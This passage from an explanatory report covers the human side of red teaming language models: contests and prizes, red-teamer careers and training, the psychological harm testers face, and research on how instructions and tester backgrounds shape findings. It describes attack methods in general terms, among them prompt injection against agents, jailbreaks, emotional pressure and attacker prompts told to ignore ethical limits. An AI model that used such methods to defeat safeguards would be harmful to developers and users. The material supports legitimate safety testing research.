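The 2024 exercise at the same conference was harder. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes it as a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn money, a contestant had to show that the model's published documentation needed to change, which a single bad answer could not do. A panel from the model's safety programme judged the submissions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow who won the grand prize for the best single submission, explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI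 Red-Teaming Challenge* that the aim was to find major flaws in the model instead of one-off jailbreaks. This is closer to professional work, because a developer needs to know how general a failure is before deciding how to repair it.

HackAPrompt began in 2023 as a contest with prizes for attacking chatbots. Its organiser, Learn Prompting, reports more than 3,000 participants and 600,000 submitted prompts. The objective at nearly every level was to make the model print a fixed phrase. Inie and colleagues wonder whether that shaped the strategies people used, and it probably did. A fixed phrase makes judging easy, but it also means nobody in such a contest has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

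OpenAI sponsored the second edition of HackAPrompt. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* announced a $50,000 track on weapons and explosives and a $60,000 track that included agents. A contest that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025 had paid out more prize money, $171,800, although HackAPrompt's organiser called its own contest the largest AI safety competition ever. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes, or about one in 29.

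Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are offering $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against agents. When the Arena first opened in September 2024, contestants attacked chatbots, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical knowledge. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The Arena's community hasn't shrunk, but he thinks it would have without a lot of work by the company.

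### Three careers

Joey Melo worked as a penetration tester, most recently at Packetlabs, and taught himself about AI in his spare time. In March 2025 the security company Pangea opened a contest to outwit a chatbot. Shikarpur (2025) reports in *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory* that the contest offered $10,000 in prize money and drew entrants from over 80 countries. Melo spent the whole month on it. When an attempt failed, he read about the problem and tried again. He won every level, and Pangea hired him that June. He is now a principal security researcher at CrowdStrike, which bought Pangea later that year.

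In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, Melo says that his years of penetration testing helped, above all the mindset. He begins with reconnaissance, as in an ordinary penetration test, by finding out what a chatbot is for, what it can do and where it refuses. He also works through a list of about 15 basic problems. One is whether someone could corrupt the material that a model learns from, which a contest about jailbreaks alone would not have taught him to check.

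Valen Tagliabue studied psychology and cognitive science. According to HackAPrompt, he took up red teaming in 2023 and won first place and more than $5,000 in its first competition. He was later the first to beat all eight challenges in a contest Anthropic held to test a set of filters, and he won over $23,000. He now red teams full time for leading AI laboratories. HackAPrompt tells his story to advertise red teaming as a career, so it had reason to choose someone successful.

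Tagliabue specialises in emotional pressure, from flattery to threats, and reports what he finds to the developer, according to *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, the Greek magazine LiFO's retelling of an interview with the Guardian. He says money isn't his main reason for doing this work, and some of it has distressed him.

Kellin Pelrine took a more academic route. His profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Kellin Pelrine*, lists a doctorate in AI and master's degrees in economics and applied mathematics. He leads the technical work of a division that started with red teaming and now also tests safeguards more broadly. According to the profile, his teams have improved the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

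Melo and Tagliabue got noticed by winning contests, and neither account mentions an examination in AI. But thousands of other people entered the same contests without getting a job through them. The two careers show that people can enter the field from either background, but not which one is better. The table lists what each background seems likely to contribute, judging by its field's methods.

| Background | What it brings | What the newcomer has to learn |
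|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Studying a system before attacking it, staying within an agreed scope, writing a report that others can follow | Repeating an attack often enough to measure it, and judging harm when nobody has broken in |
| Psychology | Ideas about which wordings work, and the habit of changing one thing at a time | What the model is connected to, how ordinary software fails, and which findings about people don't carry over |
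| Machine-learning research | Understanding of how training shapes answers, automated attacks, statistics | What real attackers want, and how to work with a host who has a product to protect |
| Medicine, law or another subject | Recognising an answer that is wrong or dangerous | How to look for failures on purpose instead of waiting to come across them |
| Writing or game design | Inventing situations that nobody else has tried | Keeping records, and finding out which part of a long message made the difference |

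### Courses, certificates and guides

The earliest red teamers, even professionals, learned from one another's posts. One professional told Inie and colleagues that his team had a method from academic research for attacking older kinds of model, which output a number. When models began to output text, the team started over and copied what people on Twitter had been doing for six months.

Contests have since become a form of training. The new Arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between competitions, and it issues certificates that people can show to employers. Gray Swan invites the best performers to join paid testing of real systems. According to Kahn, Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Fredrikson has an interest in attracting people to the platform, however, and he also says that the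 work has become much more technical. His two claims are compatible if "fairly competent" means competent at red teaming chatbots.

Security firms use the same format. HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, and Bozdemir and Bertollo, in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, describe the tasks as getting a model to produce particular output or to reveal sensitive data. (CTF stands for "capture the flag", the usual name for a hacking contest with set puzzles.)

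More conventional teaching comes from people in the field. Coursera, which sells online courses, lists Matteo Dora as an instructor. He left academic research in neuroscience and applied mathematics to lead a safety team at Giskard, a company that tests AI applications. Researchers can also use the DAMAGeR tutorial by Nagireddy and colleagues.

A certificate earned by solving challenges is good evidence that its holder can get a model to break a rule. An employer also needs to know whether the holder can write a threat model, agree a scope, estimate how often an attack works and tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. A better examination would give each candidate two days to test a system like the furniture shop's assistant and write a report. The examiners could plant one flaw that an attack exposes 3 times in 100, to see who repeats the attack often enough to find it, and another in the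 refund software, to see who looks beyond the chat window. Skilled people would need many hours to mark these reports, which helps to explain why platforms prefer puzzles that a program can mark.

The main reference works come from computer security. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, lists the ten most important vulnerabilities in applications built on language models, including prompt injection, corrupted training data and the disclosure of sensitive information. Its community chose the ten after debating what counted as a vulnerability in these applications. NIST classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance keeps a database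 of flaws and incidents. Learners can also practise with free tools such as NVIDIA's garak, which tests a model for more than 120 categories of vulnerability.

Psychology is nearly absent from these guides. Inie and colleagues note that NIST's classification deals more with tangible outcomes than with cognitive or psychological processes. That is reasonable in a guide for defenders, who need to know what an attack could damage, but it gives a learner little help in deciding what to type. Learners who want to know how a change of wording affects an answer have to turn to research papers, such as those on persuasion, or learn by practice.

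Employers seem to want more of this knowledge than the guides supply. *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, an article on the Croatian news site Dnevnik.hr, reports that staff at the testing company Mindgard say their work sometimes resembles psychology more than computer science. If so, security courses could easily add a psychology module. It should teach experimental method as well as Cialdini's list, so that a learner who tries the list's seven principles can use a good control message to find out whether any of them made a difference.

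### Do experts find more than novices?

The evidence suggests that skill matters on difficult problems with a set goal. In a contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box, 504 people registered and 217 took an active part. The completion rate fell from about 98% for the first challenge, which took only a simple attack, to about 34% for the last, which had layered defences.

Inie and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024) with 92 people of varied backgrounds. Participants without training in computing or language models could jailbreak the models effectively, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Self-ratings are a rough measure of expertise, since a confident person may keep trying for longer.

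Practice would explain these results just as well as formal training would, and the lawyer who led the first Arena had presumably not studied computer security. The skills needed also depend on what people are looking for, since the false premises that worked so well at DEF CON required no hacking skill.

A crowd can also make up for a lack of skill, up to a point. Suppose an expert has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw in a day, and a novice has a 5% chance. Ten novices working separately have about a 40% chance that at least one of them will find it (1 − 0.95^10), which is better than the expert's chance but takes ten days' work instead of one. If they all copy the same attacks, their chance may be barely higher than a single novice's. And if finding the flaw requires a server that no novice knows how to set up, adding more novices will not help.

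Expertise may matter most after the attack, when someone has to judge what it produced. Oathout and colleagues use cybersecurity specialists to judge whether a program is dangerous, while a novice might report the same program as a disaster or overlook it. A fair comparison would give experts and novices the same system and the same number of hours. Judges who didn't know who wrote each report would then count the separate flaws and rate the severity of each. Contest scoreboards can't provide this comparison because they mostly count successes at tasks the organisers chose.

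### Is there a profession yet?

Red teaming of language models has, in partial form, three features of professions such as medicine and law: a shared body of knowledge, a qualification people need before they practise, and an organisation that can stop them from practising.

Their shared knowledge consists mainly of catalogues of attacks and is less settled on method. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, found that most exercises followed four steps: gather some critical thinkers, give them access, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. A security engineer would notice that these steps include no threat model and no retest. Practitioners who had done red teaming in other fields often told the researchers that typing prompts at a model ignores what those fields had learned. After the 2024 exercise at DEF CON, CSET's *Revisiting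 AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour, but CSET's researchers still had to ask people at the conference how companies did the work in practice.

Entry requirements vary with the job. In its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer*, July AI seeks "writers, storytellers and creative thinkers". NVIDIA wants a security background for half of its work. Gray Swan vets participants in its private contests, where some models run without safeguards, and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. Each employer or organiser sets its own test, and others don't have to accept the result.

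There is more agreement about conduct. Red teamers in the interview study refused to take credit for other people's attacks. NVIDIA describes coordinated disclosure as common practice for flaws in language models, and Melo says that selling a flaw to criminals would make no sense to him when he could lose his career and his integrity. The Arena also requires a person to be in charge of each agent, since agents can now do damage on their own, and permanently bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent from competing there.

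But Gray Swan can only ban people from its own contests. A banned contestant could apply for a red-teaming job elsewhere, and the new employer might never hear about the ban. Attacking language models is now a paid occupation with specialists, employers and recognised norms of good behaviour, but it isn't yet a profession like medicine. A company hiring a red teamer would do better to ask for a past report than for a certificate.

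## What does the work do to the people who do it?

How upsetting red teaming is depends on what the tester is looking for. The security engineer who hid an instruction in a payment reference had no reason to be upset by the work. Testing whether a model would help someone exploit a child is harder on the tester, who has to think up what such a person would ask, ask it, and read the reply.

### Playing the person who wants the harm

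The best-studied comparison is with content moderators, who check social media posts and take down the harmful ones. Researchers have documented post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among them, and some moderators have sued their employers. Red teamers may also look at violent, hateful and sexual material for a living, but unlike moderators, they help to make it.

In Gillespie and colleagues' account, the red teamer takes on the character of an adversary, such as a harasser or a trafficker, invents a plan this person might follow, and judges the model's response. Sometimes the character is a vulnerable user instead, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants advice on dieting. Preparing for a role can take research. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, interviewed a red teamer who read white supremacist blogs to learn how people write there.

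The target also responds, and if it refuses, the red teamer has to stay in character and find a better way to ask. She succeeds only when it produces what she hopes to prevent. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done this work, proposed a motto for red teams in the Boston Globe in 2024: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A red teamer who has just devised something cruel may wonder what kind of person could think of it, whereas a moderator who removes a cruel post can attribute the cruelty to someone else.

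Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Gillespie and colleagues think red teamers are at risk of it, and compare the danger to the loss of self that undercover police officers sometimes experience.

### Lessons from four other jobs

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this work "interactional labor". For each stage of it, they looked for people who already do something similar.

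| Profession | What the work has in common with red teaming | Hazard | Protection that red teams could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing someone harmful | Mistaking the character's thoughts for their own, nightmares | De-roling and debriefing after each session |
| Therapists | Facing a supply of harm that never ends | Compassion fatigue, a sense that the work is pointless | Varied assignments, a sense of shared purpose |
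| Conflict photographers | Recording what they have witnessed | Trauma from the images | Limiting exposure like a dose of radiation, learning one's own warning signs |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material again and again | Distress that builds up | Support from colleagues, smaller pictures, no sound |

De-roling is a theatre practice in which actors, after a performance, do something that reminds them who they are apart from the character. In a debriefing, they also talk with others about how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could picture the malicious user as a separate person working alongside them. Actors ideally de-role in a separate room, but many red teamers work remotely, so they could instead keep one user name or chat program for attacks and another for everything else. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the flaws that red teamers find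 but may not cover their feelings, so people from rival companies could perhaps debrief together.

Managers could give red teamers a sense of purpose by telling them which safety features resulted from their findings. Moderators felt most motivated when they learned they had helped save a child, but they had no regular way of finding out.

Pendse and colleagues also want red teamers to have more secure employment, because many work from project to project without employer health insurance. They suggest an organisation that bargains across companies, as the union SAG-AFTRA does for American actors. SAG-AFTRA members qualify for health insurance after earning roughly $27,540 or working more than 106 days.

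These arguments all rely on analogy. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data and tried none of their proposals on red teamers. They argue that taking part can do more damage than watching, citing studies of slaughterhouse workers and veterans. Veterans who had killed had more symptoms of PTSD than others with similar exposure to violence. But these workers and veterans had killed animals or people, while a red teamer knows she is typing to a program. Much of what she reads also describes events that never happened, whereas a moderator may have to watch a recording of a real assault.

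Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a computer-generated learner, to whom participants gave electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker, though still above their starting level, when participants could communicate with her only through text, which is fairly close to a conversation with a chatbot. The experiment measured stress only during a single session, though, and a person who does similar work every week for a year might get used to it or get steadily worse.

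### What researchers have measured

There is less direct evidence than the analogies suggest, and it is more mixed. Anthropic asked the people who attacked its models in 2022 about their wellbeing. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that those testers felt positive about the task, and for evidence of harm they rely heavily on Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023.

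Most of the 67 people were moderators or data labellers. Only nine did any red teaming, and five of them also did other content work. Among the 22 interviewees, seven did some red teaming, including one who did only that.

In the interviews, Zhang and colleagues found moral injury, and the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about it. The survey answers were milder. On average, the 67 rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" and said nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The red teamers also had less exposure to such material than the others, with a median of 15 hours a week, while 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours on it. Pendse and colleagues list nightmares and symptoms of PTSD among the things red teamers report. Some red teamers surely have them, but the survey gives no reason to think they are typical.

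The contest winner Valen Tagliabue told Jamie Bartlett of the Guardian in April 2026 that he sees the worst humanity has produced. The work distressed him despite his experience and his study of psychology, but one case isn't enough to tell how many others feel the same.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the feelings of 20 people before and after red teaming. The participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans assume to be less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice.

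Participants' distress rose sharply, on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes (Cohen's *d* of 1.08), which psychologists count as a large effect. Negative feelings rose by nearly as much. Participants also became more conscious of prejudice and thought less well of their group's standing, but their self-esteem as individuals and their positive feelings did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions, such as a pounding heart or a feeling of shame, for which the researchers recommended follow-up support. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and in interviews participants described a sense of agency from protecting others.

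Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which probably made the group hardier than the average volunteer. But they also chose people whom this prejudice had already hurt, so the chatbot's answers were about them. Testers who draw out insults against somebody else might be much less affected.

The study doesn't settle whether playing a part is worse than reading, because it had no comparison group that only read the same answers. People who felt more frustrated by the task had larger rises in negative feelings, and those who reported more effort tended to lose self-esteem. Kim and colleagues report no such link between successful attacks and distress, although the interviews in *AURA* give reason to expect one. With only 20 people, these correlations are just hints about what makes the work hard and a starting point for further research.

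### Small teams with little support

Red teamers also have to tell colleagues that their product is faulty. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, including company employees, outside contractors, a product manager and five university researchers. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, more than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

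In companies, red teams were often small, junior and brought in late. Eleven interviewees said that testing began only after the software was built, when any serious finding would mean expensive changes. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending "blue team". Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. On the fifth day of testing, one man's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. When another red teamer found a way into the system behind a weather-prediction product, the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

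Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. Red teamers looked after one another or put up with it, and one felt he was adding to his colleagues' distress. Another said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health".

A woman who worked for an e-commerce company said that women gradually took over the testing of sexual content on her team, which was mostly male when she joined. A senior male colleague said that looking at generated pornography had affected his sex life, and the manager thought the work could harm men's health. Managers replaced the men with women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to leave, until women did all of this work. By her account, the managers moved the men because the work made them uncomfortable, but assumed that the women would cope.

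Ren and colleagues conclude that red teaming falls disproportionately on marginalised groups, including women. But 15 of their 17 interviewees were men, and the account of sexual content rests mainly on one woman. That account is a believable description of how a company can drift into an unfair arrangement, and other companies could easily check whether they have done the same by comparing who tests what now with who tested it a year ago.

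### Why support may not reach people

The simplest remedy is to offer counselling, but people may not use it. All 67 people in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, and 72% had used it. Among the red teamers, five out of nine had used it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as under-use and attribute it partly to the newness of the role. Nine people are too few to establish under-use, because even if they were a random sample, the true share among red teamers could be from about 21% to 86%.

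Gillespie and colleagues explain why low use of a support service is hard to interpret. People may stay away because of stigma, or because they don't know that help is available. Employees may also worry about their performance targets or losing their jobs. When nobody used the on-call therapists at the 2023 DEF CON contest, the organisers took this as a sign of safety.

To know whether red teamers are coping, an employer has to monitor their moods, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that this easily becomes workplace surveillance. A manager could use the records to decide whose contract to renew. Finding severe harm also increases the employer's legal liability, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. Pendse and colleagues recommend clearly separating the employer from whoever provides support. That would help with the surveillance problem, but the employer would learn less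 about which tasks to change.

Employment arrangements make it even harder to support red teamers consistently. Staff red teamers usually have secure jobs, but they may not be free to refuse an assignment. Volunteers get only the support that event organisers choose to provide. Developers also pass some of the work to outside vendors, often overseas, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult to trace who is doing the work or to enforce labour protections. A developer in California could promise counselling to every tester without knowing whether a vendor's temporary workers in another country had received any.

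Colleagues may be the most useful source of help. Pendse et al. cite a study of content moderators by Spence et al., which found lower distress among moderators who talked to colleagues and among those who had mental health services available, but not among those who used the services. The services may still help, since the most distressed people are probably the most likely to use them, and that alone could hide a benefit.

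Support from coworkers suits a company's red team better than a contractor who works alone at home under a non-disclosure agreement. Gillespie and colleagues think the informal communities where red teamers trade techniques online could help, particularly people who don't want to tell their families what they have seen.

### Leaving the worst tasks to programs

Having a program write the attacks could spare red teamers some of the guilt of inventing them, even if a person still reads the answers. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that sending a model prompts from a prepared list was reassuring because they could think "I didn't come up with this".

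People have to label harmful examples before a program can learn to recognise them. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* described this labelling as repetitive and mentally exhausting, and compared the idea that it protects red teamers to a chicken-and-egg problem.

Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully automate judgements about contested and changing subjects. They argue that partial automation may make the remaining workers even less visible and divert money from looking after them. Pendse and colleagues add that these workers could be left with the most extreme material, which is rare in the data used to train the automated systems. People might then spend fewer hours on this work but find each hour worse.

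This is a good reason for companies that automate to publish how many people still read the material, for how long, and what kind of material they read, though it hardly justifies making someone read a thousand vile answers that a program could sort. A report that gave only the number of attacks run by programs would leave out the people who still do the reading.

### What is still unknown

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a workshop on the subject, organised partly by staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, and asked how organisations could protect red teamers from harm. The later studies don't answer that question, and none of them shows what share of red teamers suffer lasting harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group for a year or more, including those who leave, because a survey of current staff misses anyone who quit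 in distress.

It is also unclear which part of the work causes the distress. It could be inventing the harm, playing the role, reading the answer, or arguing with managers who don't want to hear about it. An experiment could separate the first three. One group would draw out harmful answers themselves, a second would send attacks from a prepared list, and a third would only read the resulting conversations. If all three ended up equally distressed, helping people step out of the role (de-roling) would address the wrong problem, and companies should focus on reducing how much people read.

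These studies also did not test whether any protective measure works for red teamers. Kim and colleagues gave their participants a breathing exercise and a debriefing, but only after the last questionnaire. No participant later reported lasting distress, but they might have recovered just as well without either. A company with a large red team could test de-roling by offering it to a randomly chosen half of the team and to the rest six months later. Someone outside the company should survey both groups, because red teamers who fear losing their contracts may tell their employer they are fine even if they are not.

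## How far do the testers and their instructions decide what is found?

What a red team finds depends partly on what the organisers tell it to do and partly on who is in it. The 20 volunteers whose distress Kim and colleagues measured were told to look only for prejudice against graduates of regional universities. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. The exercise couldn't have revealed whether the same chatbots leak private data or give bad medical advice, because nobody asked the volunteers to test for either.

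### The framing effect

A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to the same problem because it is worded differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1981. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second programme had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme.

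The other group read descriptions of the same programmes that counted deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

Instructions to a red team also put a problem into words. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues ask how much those words affect the results. They started with 228 published exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that relied on programs, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrow a subject it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise around it:

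- the testers' expertise
- the system they attack
- what they may do
- their role
- how someone evaluates the results
- the format of reports
- limits on time and attempts
- whether testers work at the same time
- what they get for taking part

Red-teaming exercises vary so widely that two teams could test the same chatbot for the same harm with instructions that have almost nothing in common. Anthropic told its crowdworkers in 2022 to make the AI "behave badly" without defining harm, while other organisers list categories with criteria for each. One exercise limited messages to 30 words. Some exercises lasted half an hour and others two weeks, and payments ranged from $38 to $2,000. Organisers often tell human testers what they must not do, but they often tell attacking programs to ignore legal and ethical limits, probably because the attacking model would otherwise refuse.

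### 22,500 simulated attacks

Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the South Korean study, all written for people. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy), at three levels of detail for each. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added a request for directions for making a particular poison.

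This produced 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3). The same model wrote 100 attacks from each set and repeatedly refined them using feedback, against five target models that anyone can download. That makes 22,500 attacks (45 × 100 × 5), of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the targets' answers.

| What differed in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
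| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages do not show. More detail lowered the success rate for autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%) and physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%). For psychological harm, the rate was 20.7% at the lowest level of detail, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% at the highest. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only physical harm, but about 5% did when they named loss of life or the poison. Feffer and colleagues think that naming such a severe harm triggered the model's refusals, and that vaguer requests avoided them.

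They also compared these effects with the effect of changing the target model. A typical change of model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. From a starting success rate of 17%, the first change would raise the rate to about 21% and the second to about 20%. They conclude that the kind of harm being tested matters nearly as much as the model.

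That conclusion depends on which models they tested. When they added a leading commercial model as a sixth target, the typical difference between models rose to a factor of about 5.7 (*e*^1.742), because the new model resisted attacks much better. The choice of subject can still change the result, but much less than how well the model is defended.

### How well do the effects hold up?

Feffer and colleagues repeated the simulation with the commercial model in two ways. When they used it as the target, attacks succeeded less often than against the other models. Definitions still made a statistically significant difference. Examples and level of detail did too, but only barely, and length did not (*p* = 0.328).

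A version of the commercial model also took over rewriting the instructions and attacking. It succeeded more often than the first attacker, and level of detail and length again mattered. The effects of examples and definitions were no longer clear until the researchers stopped adjusting for other differences between the five original texts. They did this because examples and definitions never varied within a text, so the analysis couldn't easily separate their effects from those of the text's other features.

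I find the evidence on examples and definitions weak because only two of the five original texts contain examples, and only two define harm. Each comparison is therefore between two texts and three others, and the texts also differ in purpose, tone and length. Sending thousands more attacks doesn't add any texts. Even if the two with examples had been the most successful, that would happen by chance one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick two texts out of five. Removing the allowance for other differences makes the result look more certain without solving this problem. The evidence on length has a similar weakness, since the originals ran from 73 to 373 words and the rewritten versions kept much of their structure.

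The researchers deliberately varied how detailed the instructions were, but the subject changed too. For autonomy, the least detailed instructions were about people losing control of their own decisions. The next level was about misuse of copyright, and the most detailed asked for a long passage from a particular novel. A lower success rate at that level may mean only that models tend to refuse to reproduce novels. A better test would use several subjects at every level.

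The analogy with Tversky and Kahneman is also loose. Their two descriptions gave exactly the same information, whereas an example gives a red teamer a new idea and a definition changes what counts as success. The attackers in the simulation were also language models, whose output is known to change even with formatting. Instructions may affect people less, because an experienced tester can ignore poor advice, or they may affect them more. Feffer and colleagues accept that their simulation can't replace research on people and hope it will encourage such research.

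An organiser could easily run an experiment closer to the original by telling half the red teamers that a chatbot's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and the other half that 5% of attacks get past them. Both groups would then test the same chatbot for the same number of hours. If one group gave up sooner or found different flaws, that would be a framing effect in the strict sense.

Organisers can publish their instructions without waiting for that experiment. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers were told to do. If the exact text could help criminals, they suggest describing the instructions under the thirteen headings instead.

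### What instructions leave out

Instructions that raise the success rate don't necessarily reveal more kinds of harm. Automated attackers tend to repeat whatever works, and people given an example may likewise write variations on it and overlook other flaws.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to plan coverage in advance. In January 2024 their team at Google DeepMind had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. A program assembled separate instructions for each conversation, specifying a rule to break, how hard to push and a situation to imitate, such as looking for information. The tester chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group, such as Asian women.

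Naming race and gender together affected what the tests found. The model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped answers about one race than another, or about one gender than another. But race and gender together explained its failures better than the two added separately, and it repeated stereotypes more readily about women of colour than about white men. This last result came from exploratory tests, so it needs repeating. A team told to test race and gender one at a time could not have found it.

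Weidinger and colleagues also compared samples of conversations from their own exercise, Anthropic's in 2022, the 2023 DEF CON contest, and real use, where users had reported a model for behaving badly. Software sorted the conversations into 20 groups by subject. About 42% of those from the team's exercise fell into two groups about gender and race, as the instructions intended. Anthropic's were most often requests for help with malicious acts, and DEF CON's often concerned passwords and personal data.

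They infer that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. That is reasonable for Anthropic's exercise, but DEF CON's organisers had set contestants particular challenges, including ones about hidden credit card numbers and faulty mathematics, so groups about financial data and mathematics are to be expected. The contest therefore provides little evidence about open-ended instructions, though it is further evidence that testers look for what organisers direct them to find.

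About 30% of the real conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of the DeepMind team's conversations and about half a percent of those from each of the other two exercises. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the software may have grouped conversations partly by writing style and the conversations came from different models. Still, a gap this large suggests that the testers in all three exercises paid little attention to something ordinary users often complained about.

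### Do testers' backgrounds matter?

Weidinger and colleagues also compared testers who belonged to the group the attack targeted with testers who didn't. Group members were no better at attacking the model, getting it to break the rule they were testing in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. Chance could easily explain the difference.

Membership made more difference when people judged the answers. Members of the group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables.) The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but too small to be sure of for stereotypes. Most conversations had judges of only one kind, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the conversations. It would be better to have both kinds of judge read every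 conversation.

In their written explanations, members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had said, and they were more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer.

The South Korean study better illustrates what personal experience can add to an attack. One volunteer, a private tutor, had heard that parents in wealthy districts prefer tutors from prestigious universities. He asked a chatbot to write a conversation in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then talks about the tutor to a friend. Kim and colleagues argue that outsiders may miss this prejudice because they see university rank as a fair measure of effort. But they recruited no outsiders for comparison, and the volunteers judged their own success.

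The two studies are compatible. Most Americans know the common stereotypes about race and gender, even those about groups they don't belong to, so outsiders in the DeepMind exercise could use them in attacks as well as group members could. Fewer people know what parents say about a tutor from the wrong university. Lived experience probably helps an attacker most with prejudices that outsiders rarely hear.

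An organiser with little money should therefore usually first make sure that the judges include people from the affected groups. Judging is a substantial part of the work. In the DeepMind exercise, it took 1,622 hours, compared with 1,614 for attacking.

### Clinicians and faith leaders

Professional knowledge matters for the same reason. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge the medical conversations and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs.

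In October 2025 OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 model answers in conversations about serious mental-health problems. Depending on the problem, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers, so a company that asks a single expert could get a different result from one that asks several. OpenAI also chose the clinicians and published the results itself.

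Religious leaders, like clinicians, have relevant experience. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, point out that most people in the world seek support outside psychology in a crisis, often from a religious community. People also ask chatbots for spiritual guidance. Lutz and Weyl held a workshop in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders tested ChatGPT-5, and supplemented the workshop with a computational audit.

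The leaders found vulnerabilities that could harm communities as well as individuals. In a hypothetical case, a grieving man asks a chatbot whether he has to attend a week of mourning with relatives he dislikes, and it kindly tells him to put his own needs first. A clinician might approve of the answer, but a rabbi might worry about what happens to the family and the custom if thousands of mourners get the same advice.

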